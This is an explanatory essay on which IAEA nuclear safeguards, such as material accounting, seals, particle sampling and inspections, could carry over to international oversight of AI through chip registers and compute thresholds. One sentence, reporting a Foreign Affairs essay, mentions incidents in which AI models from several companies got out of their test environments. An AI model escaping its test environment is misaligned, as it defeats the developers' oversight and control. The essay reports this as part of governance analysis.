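# Fissile material and copyable software: which nuclear safeguards can work for AI

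## How nuclear safeguards work, and the AI terms the comparison needs

Nuclear safeguards are the measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. They are possible because a bomb needs particular kinds of uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can count, weigh and measure. As AI systems have grown more capable, some researchers, company leaders and officials have proposed an international agency to oversee AI in a similar way. But a trained AI model is a computer file, which anyone with access can copy in minutes and which emits nothing that instruments can detect. Proponents therefore usually treat the specialized chips that train and run the models, and the data centers that house them, as the equivalent of uranium.

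People disagree about whether that substitution works. Some hold that AI has no counterpart to plutonium. Others think chips and data centers can serve as one well enough for something like safeguards. A middle position is that monitoring could warn of a large training run but could not contain what the run produces. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) goes through 24 of the agency's tools one at a time. She observes that critics tend to reject an "IAEA for AI" wholesale, citing general differences in technology and enforcement. Assessing each tool separately seems better, because some depend on radioactivity and others only on paperwork and access.

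### Why control centers on the material

A country that wants a nuclear weapon has to obtain fissile material, design a device and build it. Obtaining the material is the hardest step, and design and assembly are relatively simple, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Controls on knowledge would therefore cover the easier steps. Fissile material is plutonium, or uranium enriched in the isotope uranium-235, that can sustain the chain reaction a weapon needs. (Isotopes are forms of one element whose atoms differ in weight.)

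Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% of it, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. The two are almost identical chemically, so enrichment plants separate them by their small difference in mass, today mostly by spinning a uranium gas in large numbers of centrifuges. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to a few percent. The IAEA classifies uranium enriched to 20% or more as high enriched uranium and treats it as direct-use material, meaning that a state could make a weapon from it without enriching it further. Operators can rearrange centrifuges that make reactor fuel so that they make weapon-usable uranium, so inspectors learn less from checking what a plant is for than from checking what it does.

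Reprocessing extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, but it forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 in the fuel captures neutrons. A reprocessing plant chemically separates the plutonium and the leftover uranium from the intensely radioactive fission products in the spent fuel. France, Britain and Japan have all built such plants for civilian purposes, chiefly to turn the plutonium into new fuel. Separated plutonium worries safeguards specialists most because it is far easier to handle than spent fuel, which is dangerous to approach and slow to work with.

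### Amounts and deadlines

The IAEA dates from 1957, four years after President Eisenhower proposed it at the United Nations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges every member state without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful use (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026). Safeguards cover less in other countries. The five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty (China, France, Russia, the UK and the US) offer selected facilities for inspection, while India, Israel and Pakistan accept safeguards only on particular items and sites (Nuclear Engineering International, *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*).

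The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This tells inspectors how much missing material should alarm them. Each amount also has a deadline, the longest time that should pass before inspectors notice it is missing.

| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
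|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | one month |
| Uranium-235 in unirradiated high enriched uranium | 25 kg | one month |
| Plutonium still in spent fuel | 8 kg | three months |
| Uranium-235 in low enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg | one year |

Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the significant quantity is a planning figure that allows for processing losses, though people often mistake it for the least material a bomb requires. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, Moore estimates, it would have to inspect about twice as often, at great expense to an agency that he says many people regard as chronically underfunded. The choice of figure is therefore partly a budget decision, and member states would fight over any change to it.

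The deadlines come from the IAEA's estimate of how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA pessimistically assumes that all the necessary plants already exist, that the state has tested its processes and that the rest of the device is ready. Under those assumptions, conversion takes seven to ten days for plutonium or high enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three weeks for their compounds, one to three months for material in spent fuel and three to twelve months for low enriched uranium. A state that diverted plutonium metal could therefore have the parts ready well within the one month that the goals in the table give inspectors.

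Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, notes that the IAEA may extend the goals in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared activity. Baker mentions critics who consider the goals outdated because modern plants enrich uranium much faster than those operating when the agency set the goals. The IAEA partly addresses this by making some short-notice visits to enrichment plants.

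### Declarations, inspections and seals

Safeguards begin when a state under a comprehensive agreement tells the IAEA about every facility that holds nuclear material, apart from uranium mines and mills and certain waste sites. Operators divide each plant into material balance areas, zones for which they can measure what enters, what leaves and what remains. They take stock, usually once a year, and the state sends the agency an itemized list. According to Krawec, the list gives each material's type, quantity, exact location and physical form, and any change since the previous report. States also give the agency the plant's design, and inspectors compare the drawings with the building during and after construction.

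Baker argues that declarations help even when a cheating state falsifies them, because the state has to tell detailed lies, and details can contradict each other. His example is Syria, which the IAEA concluded had very likely tried to build a secret reactor. Syria had bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral, and told the agency it was for shielding radiotherapy rooms in hospitals. But according to the shipping documents, the barite was for acid filtration.

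Inspectors then visit the site. Much of their work there is simple, such as counting items, reading serial numbers, measuring containers with a tape and tipping cans to feel whether the weight is right. They also use gamma-ray detectors, which identify isotopes by the energy of their radiation, and neutron counters, which estimate the mass of plutonium in a can. An inspector above a storage pool can use an image intensifier to see the faint blue glow that spent fuel produces in water, which distinguishes real fuel from a dummy. Small samples go to the agency's laboratories at Seibersdorf in Austria, where chemists measure composition far more exactly than is possible on site. Inspectors pick the items to test at random, so that an operator cannot know which drums he could empty without being caught. For the most sensitive materials at declared sites, the agency aims for a 90% chance of detecting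 a diversion.

Repeating all these measurements every week would be impractical, so once inspectors have measured a container, they close it with a seal, which shows whether anyone has opened it since. Simpler seals are single-use and have a unique number and individual markings that make them hard to counterfeit. More elaborate ones send a signal around a loop of optical fiber and log each opening electronically. The agency's cameras also record the room. If the seal is intact and the recordings show nothing unusual, the earlier measurement still holds, and the agency has kept what it calls continuity of knowledge. A broken seal proves little by itself, since people break seals by accident, so inspectors measure the material again.

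### The material balance

All of these measurements feed one equation, which operators and inspectors work out for each zone and each period:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, takes in 8,000 kg, ships out 7,900 kg and finds 570 kg when it takes stock. That leaves 500 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 570 = 30 kg unaccounted for, nearly four significant quantities. A plant of this size cannot measure its plutonium accurately enough to tell whether the 30 kg is missing or is measurement error.

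The IAEA expects the material balance of a plutonium reprocessing plant to have a relative standard deviation of about 1% (0.2% for an enrichment plant). For a plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year, 1% is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Even if no plutonium were diverted, in roughly one year out of three the balance would show a gap of more than 80 kg in one direction or the other.

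To keep false alarms rare, say 5%, inspectors set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations if measurement errors are normally distributed, which here is about 132 kg. A diverter who took exactly 132 kg would still escape detection half the time, because measurement error would push the apparent gap below the alarm threshold as often as above it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger. The smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect from the accounts is therefore 3.29 × 1% × 8,000 kg, or about 263 kg, which is roughly 33 significant quantities.

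Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published this kind of analysis in 1990. As Lyman reports it, Miller calculated that the smallest detectable loss at Japan's Rokkasho plant, designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, was 246 kg. That figure corresponds to a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year. More frequent inventories would lower it, since the error grows with the amount processed between them. With twelve inventories a year, the same formula gives about 22 kg for each month, which is still nearly three significant quantities, and the plant would have to stop every month. To detect a loss of 8 kg on an annual balance, the plant would need to measure to about 0.03%, some thirty times more precisely than the agency expects.

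To carry 200 kg of plutonium out of Rokkasho unnoticed, someone would also have to get past cameras, seals and radiation monitors, because the calculation covers only the accounts. Lyman, who wants such plants forbidden unless inspectors can give highly credible assurances, puts more weight on the calculation than a defender of the industry would. But he also cites cases in which the accounts left a question unsettled for years. At a Japanese plant that made plutonium fuel, the amount of plutonium unaccounted for had grown to about 69 kg by 1994. Much of it was probably powder stuck to the equipment, which the operator could measure in place only to within about 15%, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a bomb's worth. The operator spent $100 million to remove, clean and replace equipment, and in November 1996 it announced that the unaccounted amount had fallen below 10 kg.

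In 2005, a pipe at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant was found to have been leaking for months, and about 190 kg of plutonium in solution had collected on the floor of a closed cell. The operator's own safeguards department noticed the discrepancy before any safety instrument detected the leak, which supports the use of accountancy. But the department noticed only after about eight months, even though the operator had claimed to track its material in near real time.

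These problems arise with bulk material, the liquids, powders and gases that a plant has to weigh and sample. Fuel for most reactors arrives in assemblies, each with its own serial number, and stays in that form, so inspectors count the assemblies and check that each is genuine and whole. For such items, the IAEA expects the unaccounted amount to be exactly zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. An AI chip is also an item in this sense, so a register of chips would not have the 1% problem.

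### Stray particles and undeclared places

Everything described so far concerns material that a state has declared. A state might also misuse a declared plant, for instance by enriching uranium beyond the stated level between visits, while keeping its accounts in perfect order. To detect this, the agency takes swipe samples. An inspector wipes a surface with ultraclean cotton cloth, and a laboratory looks for particles about a thousandth of a millimeter across. Analyzing the whole cloth gives only an average, so a few grains of highly enriched uranium could go unnoticed among thousands of ordinary ones. Particle analysis measures the isotopes in each grain separately. Because particles persist, a swipe can reveal work that ended long before the inspector came. The method is so sensitive that inspectors also swipe their own hands and clothing before they enter, in case they bring in particles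 from somewhere else.

Secret plants are harder to detect, since inspectors under an ordinary agreement spend their time at places the state has named. After inspectors missed a hidden weapons programme in Iraq, the IAEA adopted a model Additional Protocol in 1997, which states may sign on top of their existing agreement. These states must report more, including uranium mines and fuel-cycle research, and must let inspectors take swipe samples at nearly any location in the country, including places not declared as nuclear. Baker adds that inspectors gain wide authority to interview people in the nuclear programme. Some powers are not yet in use. For example, the agency may not sample air and soil across a whole region until its Board of Governors approves the technique.

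The protocol's effectiveness depends on how well inspectors can choose which buildings to inspect. Some of the information they use comes from national intelligence services, which share it voluntarily and inconsistently. The IAEA also gathers its own. Krawec describes a database that collects news reports, scientific papers, commercial announcements and social media posts and refreshes twice a day, with analysts discarding the irrelevant material. Analysts compare this information with what the state has reported and what inspectors have found, and reach a judgment on each country about once a year. Many states have still not signed the protocol. Lyman wrote in 2005 that the IAEA's own head of safeguards had conceded that, even in states that have signed, it does not ensure the discovery of every undeclared activity.

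### From how far away inspectors can read the signs

Baker is right that radiation makes fissile material unusually easy to track, but this helps mainly when an inspector is already close to it. Plutonium emits neutrons spontaneously, so inspectors can measure it with a counter placed around a can, and detectors in a doorway register it as it passes. Uranium emits so few neutrons that inspectors have to bring a neutron source and cause fissions in the sample. The signal from either material fades into the natural background within meters, or tens of meters at best. Enriched uranium behind dense shielding is hard to detect even with a radiation monitor at a border crossing, because it emits few neutrons and the shielding absorbs its mostly weak gamma rays.

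Particles help inspectors detect past activity more than distant activity. Someone still has to enter the building, or at least get close to it, to collect them with a cloth.

Satellites can't detect uranium, but they can reveal the construction of a reactor or large processing plant, which is big and has roads, power lines and often cooling works around it. Baker lists satellites among the means of finding secret facilities but warns that their images can be ambiguous, which is why the right to visit the site matters so much. A small plant inside an ordinary industrial building may show no sign of its purpose in satellite images. Of all the signs of nuclear activity, an explosion can be detected from the farthest away. A network of about 300 sensor stations around the world can detect the waves and airborne particles from a test, but by then the state already has its weapon.

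So inspectors find a hidden site by combining weak long-range evidence with strong short-range evidence, and each is of limited use alone. Any scheme for AI would have to replace both kinds of evidence.

### The AI terms

The AI models discussed here, such as the language models behind chatbots, are very large mathematical functions. A model's abilities depend on its weights, the numbers learned in training. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. The weights and a modest amount of software make up a usable model, so anyone who has both and suitable hardware can run it without the developer's help. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file. It fits on a drive the size of a pocket notebook and can be sent to another continent in under fifteen minutes over a connection of ten gigabits a second.

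An AI chip is a processor specialized for training and running such models. Developers install thousands of them in data centers, buildings that provide power, cooling and fast connections between the chips. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. A chip that sustains 10^15 FLOP (a thousand trillion) per second performs about 7.8 × 10^21 in ninety days, and ten thousand such chips perform about 7.8 × 10^25.

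A training run is the computation that produces a model's weights. In the basic case, the software shows the model an enormous amount of text, compares its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this for weeks or months. Inference is the use of a trained model to get outputs. One answer takes a minute fraction of the compute of a training run, though the total across millions of users adds up. The same chips can do both, so, as with centrifuges, inspectors can't tell from the presence of the equipment what it is used for. Some proposals would set a compute threshold above which a developer must declare a training run, admit inspectors, or not carry it out. This threshold is the closest thing in AI to a significant quantity, and whoever sets it will have to make a similar compromise between caution and cost.

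Many companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access to the outputs. Others publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Once the weights are published, the developer has no practical way to recall them.

### Four properties

The comparison between uranium and AI depends on whether the controlled item is scarce, excludable, detectable and held by one owner at a time. Fissile material has all four properties, in differing degrees. It is scarce because it occurs in nature in the wrong form or hardly at all, and because enrichment and reprocessing require large plants that are difficult to build. It is excludable, meaning that its holders can in practice keep others from getting it. Physical guards help, as do the supplier countries, whose common export lists name the materials and equipment that a state without nuclear weapons may buy only under IAEA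 safeguards. It is detectable within the limits of range already described.

Model weights do poorly on these three criteria. Training a leading model is expensive, so few can produce one, but copying its weights costs almost nothing. The owner can exclude others only while the file stays secret, and no instrument outside the computer can detect the weights.

The material balance equation assumes the fourth property. If someone moves a kilogram of plutonium from a vault to a secret laboratory, the closing stock falls and the missing kilogram shows up as material unaccounted for, unless measurement error hides it. When a thief copies a set of model weights, the original stays where it was. Opening stock, additions, removals and closing stock would all be correct and the unaccounted amount would be zero, even though a rival had the model. Like plutonium, a chip can be in only one place at a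 time, which is why proposals for chip accounts (verified registers of AI chips and their locations) track hardware and not models.

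## The view that AI has no counterpart to plutonium

Chip accounts would work only if controlling chips gave someone power over who can build advanced AI, and many critics of the nuclear model doubt that it would. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, and Lauren Kahn, who studies military uses of AI, make this case in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They were responding to people such as Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and OpenAI head Sam Altman, who had both cited the IAEA as a model.

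### Three differences

Horowitz and Kahn first compare how widely people can use fission and AI. The most important political use of fission is the bomb, and nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. AI is useful in almost every industry, and they expect its most common military uses to be in areas such as decision support. They accept that a model might give an unskilled person the knowledge to make a weapon of mass destruction, though they are unsure whether this risk is real yet. But they point out that more physics PhDs would also help a country build a bomb, and that governments don't regulate doctorates like weapons.

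Few people can get plutonium or enriched uranium, so the holders can decide who else may have some. Chips are the closest equivalent in AI, and Horowitz and Kahn grant that the supply of advanced chips depends on very few firms. TSMC in Taiwan dominates production and relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML, while Nvidia dominates design. But they doubt that this is enough to make AI excludable in the same way. Smugglers reportedly already get large numbers of restricted chips into China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. The best chips will also matter less if adding compute stops producing better models.

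The last difference Horowitz and Kahn draw is in strategic value. A state either has a nuclear weapon or it doesn't, and even a crude one changes how other states treat it. They cite the Israeli and US strikes of June 2025 on Iran's enrichment sites as evidence of how much getting a weapon matters. They see AI as more like the combustion engine, where a better version gives more advantage but an old one still gives some. They allow that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might be an exception if it gave its first owner a lasting lead, but they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven.

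Their main conclusion depends on excludability. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, whose members supply states that want electricity and refuse states that want bombs. Such a cartel has power only if its members control something that nobody can get without them. Otherwise a refusal loses them a sale and gives the customer a reason to develop a substitute. Export controls on chips can therefore delay the spread of the technology but can't stop it. And if free models slightly behind the best are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, states have less reason to stockpile restricted chips.

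### How much the other side concedes

Researchers who like the nuclear comparison accept much of this view. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works cover early attempts by scientists and governments to control fission in the 1940s, rivalry between states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The review excludes works that did not engage properly with a nuclear case or made no recommendations, so the sample leans toward people who find the comparison useful. Even so, they repeatedly concede that AI is software, that it changes faster than institutions can respond, that private companies lead it, and that states share no fear of it like the one that followed Hiroshima. Most of the works that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits.

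Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because many of its uses don't require the two technologies to be alike. Researchers borrow concepts, as when Hendrycks and colleagues adapted nuclear deterrence into a theory of rival states threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. They also take warnings from failures. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the US proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, and one of the reviewed studies attributes this to Soviet suspicion that the plan would lock in American dominance. Horowitz and Kahn's objections don't apply to these uses. But proposals for inspectors and chip accounting borrow the mechanism itself, so the differences between the technologies matter. Hatz presents Baker's case for chip verification as a counterpoint to skepticism in the literature.

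Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, surveys 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI through its hardware. Ansari favors an approach modeled on the IAEA's, yet lists four limits to the analogy:

- Chips are not radioactive, so border detectors cannot pick them up.
- Model weights are copyable, although the size of the largest files may make theft somewhat easier to notice.
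- The IAEA works by the consent of states and cannot enforce anything by itself.
- The nuclear regime took decades to build and still has gaps, while AI is advancing much faster.

An AI agency would depend on consent, as the IAEA does, so only the other three weaknesses distinguish AI safeguards from nuclear ones.

Several writers made the broader case in 2026. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy considers an IAEA for AI unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). He is a researcher there, so his view is weak evidence of Russian policy. In War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to the public release of a powerful, improvable model. An essay in Foreign Affairs, which Minval Politika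 reprinted in Russian, puts more weight on politics. It argues that commercial motives drive AI companies faster than states can regulate them. It also argues that the incidents in which models from several companies got out of their test environments are unlikely to sustain public pressure for oversight, because they have so far done no large-scale damage. Stewart's *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023) had already argued that states act together only once they agree on what the danger is.

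### Uranium ore is common

To support their point about excludability, Horowitz and Kahn write that nuclear technology depends on "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials". Enriched uranium and separated plutonium are rare, but natural uranium is about as common in the Earth's crust as tin. A few countries, led by Kazakhstan, do most of the mining because their ore is cheap to extract. A state that wants a bomb needs little ore and can afford to pay more for it.

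Six tonnes of natural uranium is enough for one significant quantity. It contains about 43 kg of uranium-235, of which an enrichment plant recovers about 25 kg, the significant quantity, if its waste is still 0.3% uranium-235. As metal, six tonnes would fill about a third of a cubic meter. The world's mines produce more than 50,000 tonnes of uranium a year, enough for some 8,000 significant quantities.

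Enriching the uranium is the difficult part. One centrifuge raises the share of uranium-235 only slightly, so a plant needs many of them in sequence and many more in parallel. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, and getting 25 kg of uranium-235 out of those six tonnes, at 90% enrichment, takes about 5,400 units. Iran's first-generation centrifuge provides just under one unit a year, so a state using that model would need to run about 6,000 for a year. Each spins roughly a thousand times a second in a corrosive gas, and many break. The plutonium route is also hard because it requires a reactor and a reprocessing plant.

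During the Second World War, the United States and Britain tried to control uranium ore by buying up high-grade supplies, chiefly from the Belgian Congo. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected a shortage of uranium to hold the Soviet Union back for many years, but the Soviet Union mined ore in Central Asia and eastern Europe and tested a bomb in 1949. The Baruch Plan would have put raw materials under an international body, but the safeguards that states eventually accepted concentrate on later steps, and ordinary agreements do not cover mines. Klyman and Piliero, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), explain why nuclear transfers are easy to notice by citing reactors, fuel and centrifuges, which are all industrial products.

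Fissile material was scarce because it was hard to produce, and advanced chips are scarce for a similar reason. Silicon is plentiful, but very few firms can turn it into a leading AI chip. Training a leading model is also hard, but the trained model can be copied, as if a country could enrich uranium once and then duplicate it for its allies. If any step in making AI can serve as a point of control, as enrichment did, its product must be one that nobody can copy, which points to chip manufacturing.

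### How long chips will stay hard to make

Horowitz and Kahn's remaining argument, that the dominance of a few firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States is temporary, is much stronger. According to Ansari, TSMC dominated the production of the most advanced chips as of 2023, with Samsung and Intel the only other makers. Assessments of China differ widely. One that Ansari cites puts it generations behind in the machines that print the finest circuits, while another finds Chinese chips approaching parity with recent Western designs. Haydn Belfield, who has proposed a non-proliferation treaty for chips, thinks Chinese self-sufficiency is years if not decades away.

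In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, new factories and methods that spread a training run over many sites erode the leverage of the chip-making countries by about 2032. In the optimistic scenario, this takes until about 2036. These dates are one author's judgment and deserve limited weight, but they are a problem for proposals to build monitoring into the chips. By an estimate that Ansari uses, such monitoring would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, so work begun in 2026 would put it into wide use between about 2032 and 2034. A simple register of existing chips could start much sooner.

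In May 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed that substitution had already happened. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* quotes him saying that the Chinese company Huawei was flourishing in Nvidia's absence and exporting its products. In remarks prepared for a congressional interview that December, he warned that restrictions on American suppliers could give Huawei a protected home market, according to Business Today's *US chip restrictions could strengthen Huawei*. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, so his claims are weak evidence on their own. The mechanism is plausible, though. Ansari describes a game-theoretic model in which export controls that are too strict speed up the growth of the rival's own industry, and controls that are too loose let the rival evade them.

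Yet Huang also said in December that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. This would make little sense if other countries could easily get equivalent chips elsewhere. It seems that the countries controlling the supply of chips can deny them to others for now, at least the most advanced ones, but may choose not to. The US government, for example, has approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in return for a 25% fee, according to NDTV's *Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea' AI Chip Analogy*.

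Keeping states from enriching uranium also became harder as centrifuge designs spread, but Horowitz and Kahn don't discuss one difference from chips. A centrifuge designed in the 1970s still makes weapon-grade uranium, so a state that masters it needs nothing better. A country that learns to make five-year-old chips is still behind if the leading firms keep improving theirs, but it can use more of the old chips and pay more for electricity. Chip controls would probably keep slowing a determined rival after they could no longer shut it out.

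### Generality and degrees of advantage

AI's many uses make inspection harder, but they don't by themselves rule it out. Huang has also cited the wide use of Nvidia chips to argue against the nuclear comparison, saying that a billion people have them and that he recommends them to his family, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says comparing GPUs to atomic bombs is stupid*. Most of those people presumably own graphics cards in personal computers, whereas US export controls apply to chips above certain performance thresholds. Chemicals also have many uses, and the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons handles this by sorting them into schedules by risk and inspecting sites.

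AI's wide range of uses causes more trouble when inspectors have to decide what counts as misuse than when they track chips. A model that helps design a drug may also help design a pathogen, so an inspector who knows where the chips are may still have no forbidden use to look for. An AI agency would have to limit something cruder, such as the size of training runs, which would also restrict a lot of harmless work.

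The point about degrees of advantage holds up best. There is no known amount of compute at which a model becomes the equivalent of a bomb. The IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium is also a planning figure, but it is tied to a definite event, the building of a bomb, and an AI threshold marks nothing so definite. However, this weakens the cartel argument. If every extra chip adds some advantage, a control that lets a few thousand chips through still leaves the buyer worse off than no control would, whereas a nuclear regime that loses one bomb's worth of plutonium has failed in that case.

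The two sides disagree most about superintelligence. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two colleagues proposed an IAEA-like body for the case that Horowitz and Kahn set aside. Safeguards can reasonably seem excessive to someone who expects AI to remain a technology of gradual advantages, but not to someone who expects a sudden and lasting lead. Nuclear history can't show which expectation is right.

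### What critics would do instead

Horowitz and Kahn want governments to upgrade the bodies that already oversee the areas where people use AI, from consumer products to bank loans and weapons testing. The regulators and agreements they take as models include the US Food and Drug Administration, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates the use of radio frequencies, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks and should come first. Huang thinks product-liability law and the market already suffice, according to РБК-Україна's *Закони не потрібні*.

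Sector rules look better suited than safeguards to products that companies sell openly. A regulator can test a medical model against medical standards without knowing where its chips are. The international bodies on the list also rely heavily on their members' own interest in complying. An airline that ignores common standards may lose the right to land abroad, and a broadcaster on the wrong frequency suffers interference as well as causing it. A government training a forbidden model in secret has no such reason to cooperate, and none of these bodies has inspectors who could search for the model.

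There are also few precedents for such arrangements in information technology. In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025) expects human-level AI to follow the path of radio, the internet and automation, and finds that states have, at best, controlled such technologies through informal cooperation. Groups of government experts at the United Nations have recommended non-binding limits on cyberattacks, but multinational enforcement is still pending. No international agreement has restricted automation, though armed forces have used it since the Second World War.

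## The view that chips and data centers can play the part of fissile material

Supporters of AI safeguards mostly accept that nobody can count the copies of a trained model or call them back. They would control an earlier stage, the training run, which needs thousands of advanced chips working together in buildings with power and cooling to match. In nuclear terms, they would watch the enrichment machinery more closely than the uranium. The parts of the two technologies correspond roughly like this:

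| Nuclear weapons | AI | How well the match holds |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | AI chip | Closely: both are hard to make, and both have permitted and forbidden uses |
| Enrichment work, in separative work units | Compute, in FLOP | Closely: with more machines, the same work takes less time |
| Enriched uranium | Model weights | Badly: both are the product of the work, but anyone who holds the weights can copy them |
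| Bomb design | Training code | Fairly well: both are knowledge, which inspectors cannot count |

Shavit (2023) bases his proposal in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* on a similarity between centrifuges and chips. Just as the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or weapon material, the same data center hardware can train a harmless model or a dangerous one.

The comparison fails because trained models, unlike enriched uranium, can be copied. A state that wants material for a second bomb has to repeat the roughly 5,400 units of separative work that went into the first. Inspectors who know the capacity of every enrichment plant therefore know the most weapon material that could exist. If they knew about every AI chip, they could work out the largest number of big training runs that could have taken place, but not how many people have copies of the resulting models.

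The IAEA also normally counts uranium, while chip accounts would count machines. The closest precedent for counting machines is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. According to Baker, the deal had the agency continuously monitor the places where Iran made centrifuges and stored spare ones, and Iran had to seek approval for a wide range of nuclear-related purchases. These measures applied only to Iran and were due to expire after 10 to 25 years.

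### What Baker found in the nuclear treaties

Baker wrote his 2023 study at Stanford University, mostly while working as an independent contractor with OpenAI's policy research team. He reviewed three groups of agreements. The first is the Non-Proliferation Treaty and five regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons from areas such as Latin America and Africa. The second is the arms limits between Washington and Moscow, from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the SALT I agreement of 1972 to New START in 2010. The third is the four treaties that ban some or all nuclear tests. For each group, he looked at how the parties checked compliance, whether they caught violations, and what states had objected to during negotiations.

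In each group, the strongest system in wide use has had no known major failure, though few states have tested one by committing a serious violation. Baker then asks whether the same approach could verify rules on AI training that needs very large numbers of specialized chips. He leaves out small models and does not claim that chip-based checks could address every important risk from AI. He expects three main obstacles, and for each he looks for a nuclear case in which states accepted something at least as difficult.

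Secrecy is one obstacle, because companies and governments will not want foreigners near their chips. But nearly all states told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the US and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. In New START inspections, the host opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Cost is another obstacle. Baker estimates that inspecting chips would take about the same share of the world economy as nuclear inspections do, or at any rate less than ten times that share.

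The remaining obstacle is that no agency has the legal authority or the experience. The IAEA's system also started small, covering only research and experimental reactors. According to an IAEA history that Baker quotes, states would then have regarded short-notice inspections as an inadmissible infringement of their sovereignty. The US and the Soviet Union checked compliance with their first arms limits by satellite alone, and accepted inspectors 15 years later.

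Baker concludes that two preparations would reduce the foreseeable difficulties to ones that states have managed before. Researchers need to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing their users' secrets. States need to set up an initial verification system, even an incomplete one, with powers they can extend quickly. As evidence that flexible powers are valuable, he cites the response after inspectors missed Iraq's weapons programme. The IAEA soon began using powers it already held, such as environmental sampling, while changes that national legislatures had to ratify took years longer and still do not apply everywhere.

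The conclusion depends heavily on the research preparation. Nuclear history can show that states will let inspectors near secret objects under the right precautions. It can't show that anyone will find a reliable way to check what a chip has computed, because no nuclear inspector has ever had to do that. Baker acknowledges this in an appendix on how far the analogy holds. He lists several similarities:

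- Equipment has both permitted and forbidden uses.
- Inspectors work close to sensitive information.
- The rules bind companies as well as governments.
- Cheating states can devote great resources to hiding violations.
- Verified accounts of physical items help.

The appendix names other differences besides the checking of computation. Negotiators of nuclear treaties had seen what the weapons could do, while some of the risks from AI are still speculative. AI also has no obvious counterpart to particle sampling, because an operator who finishes a forbidden training run and returns to permitted work leaves no traces on the data center's walls for an inspector to swipe.

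The other difference favors AI safeguards, because advanced chips come from a more concentrated supply chain than nuclear material does. According to Shavit, fewer than two dozen facilities in the world in 2023 could make chips at 14 nanometers or below, the class that efficient AI training requires. Horowitz and Kahn expect such concentration to fade, and if it does, the countries that now control the supply will lose their power to refuse customers. A register of chips doesn't depend on that power. If China builds more advanced factories, inspectors can still count the chips, as long as China has joined the scheme and declares the factories. To find undeclared factories, Shavit suggests monitoring sales of lithography equipment, the machines that print circuits onto silicon.

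### Chip accounts, from the factory to destruction

Baker also sketches how a verified register of chips might work. He says he means only to show that inspectors could verify one mainly with methods that have worked before, not to recommend it. States would have to report all cutting-edge AI chips and the machines that make them, and ensure that the chips keep certain design features, including a unique identifier. They would also have to keep data-center chips at a few types of declared site.

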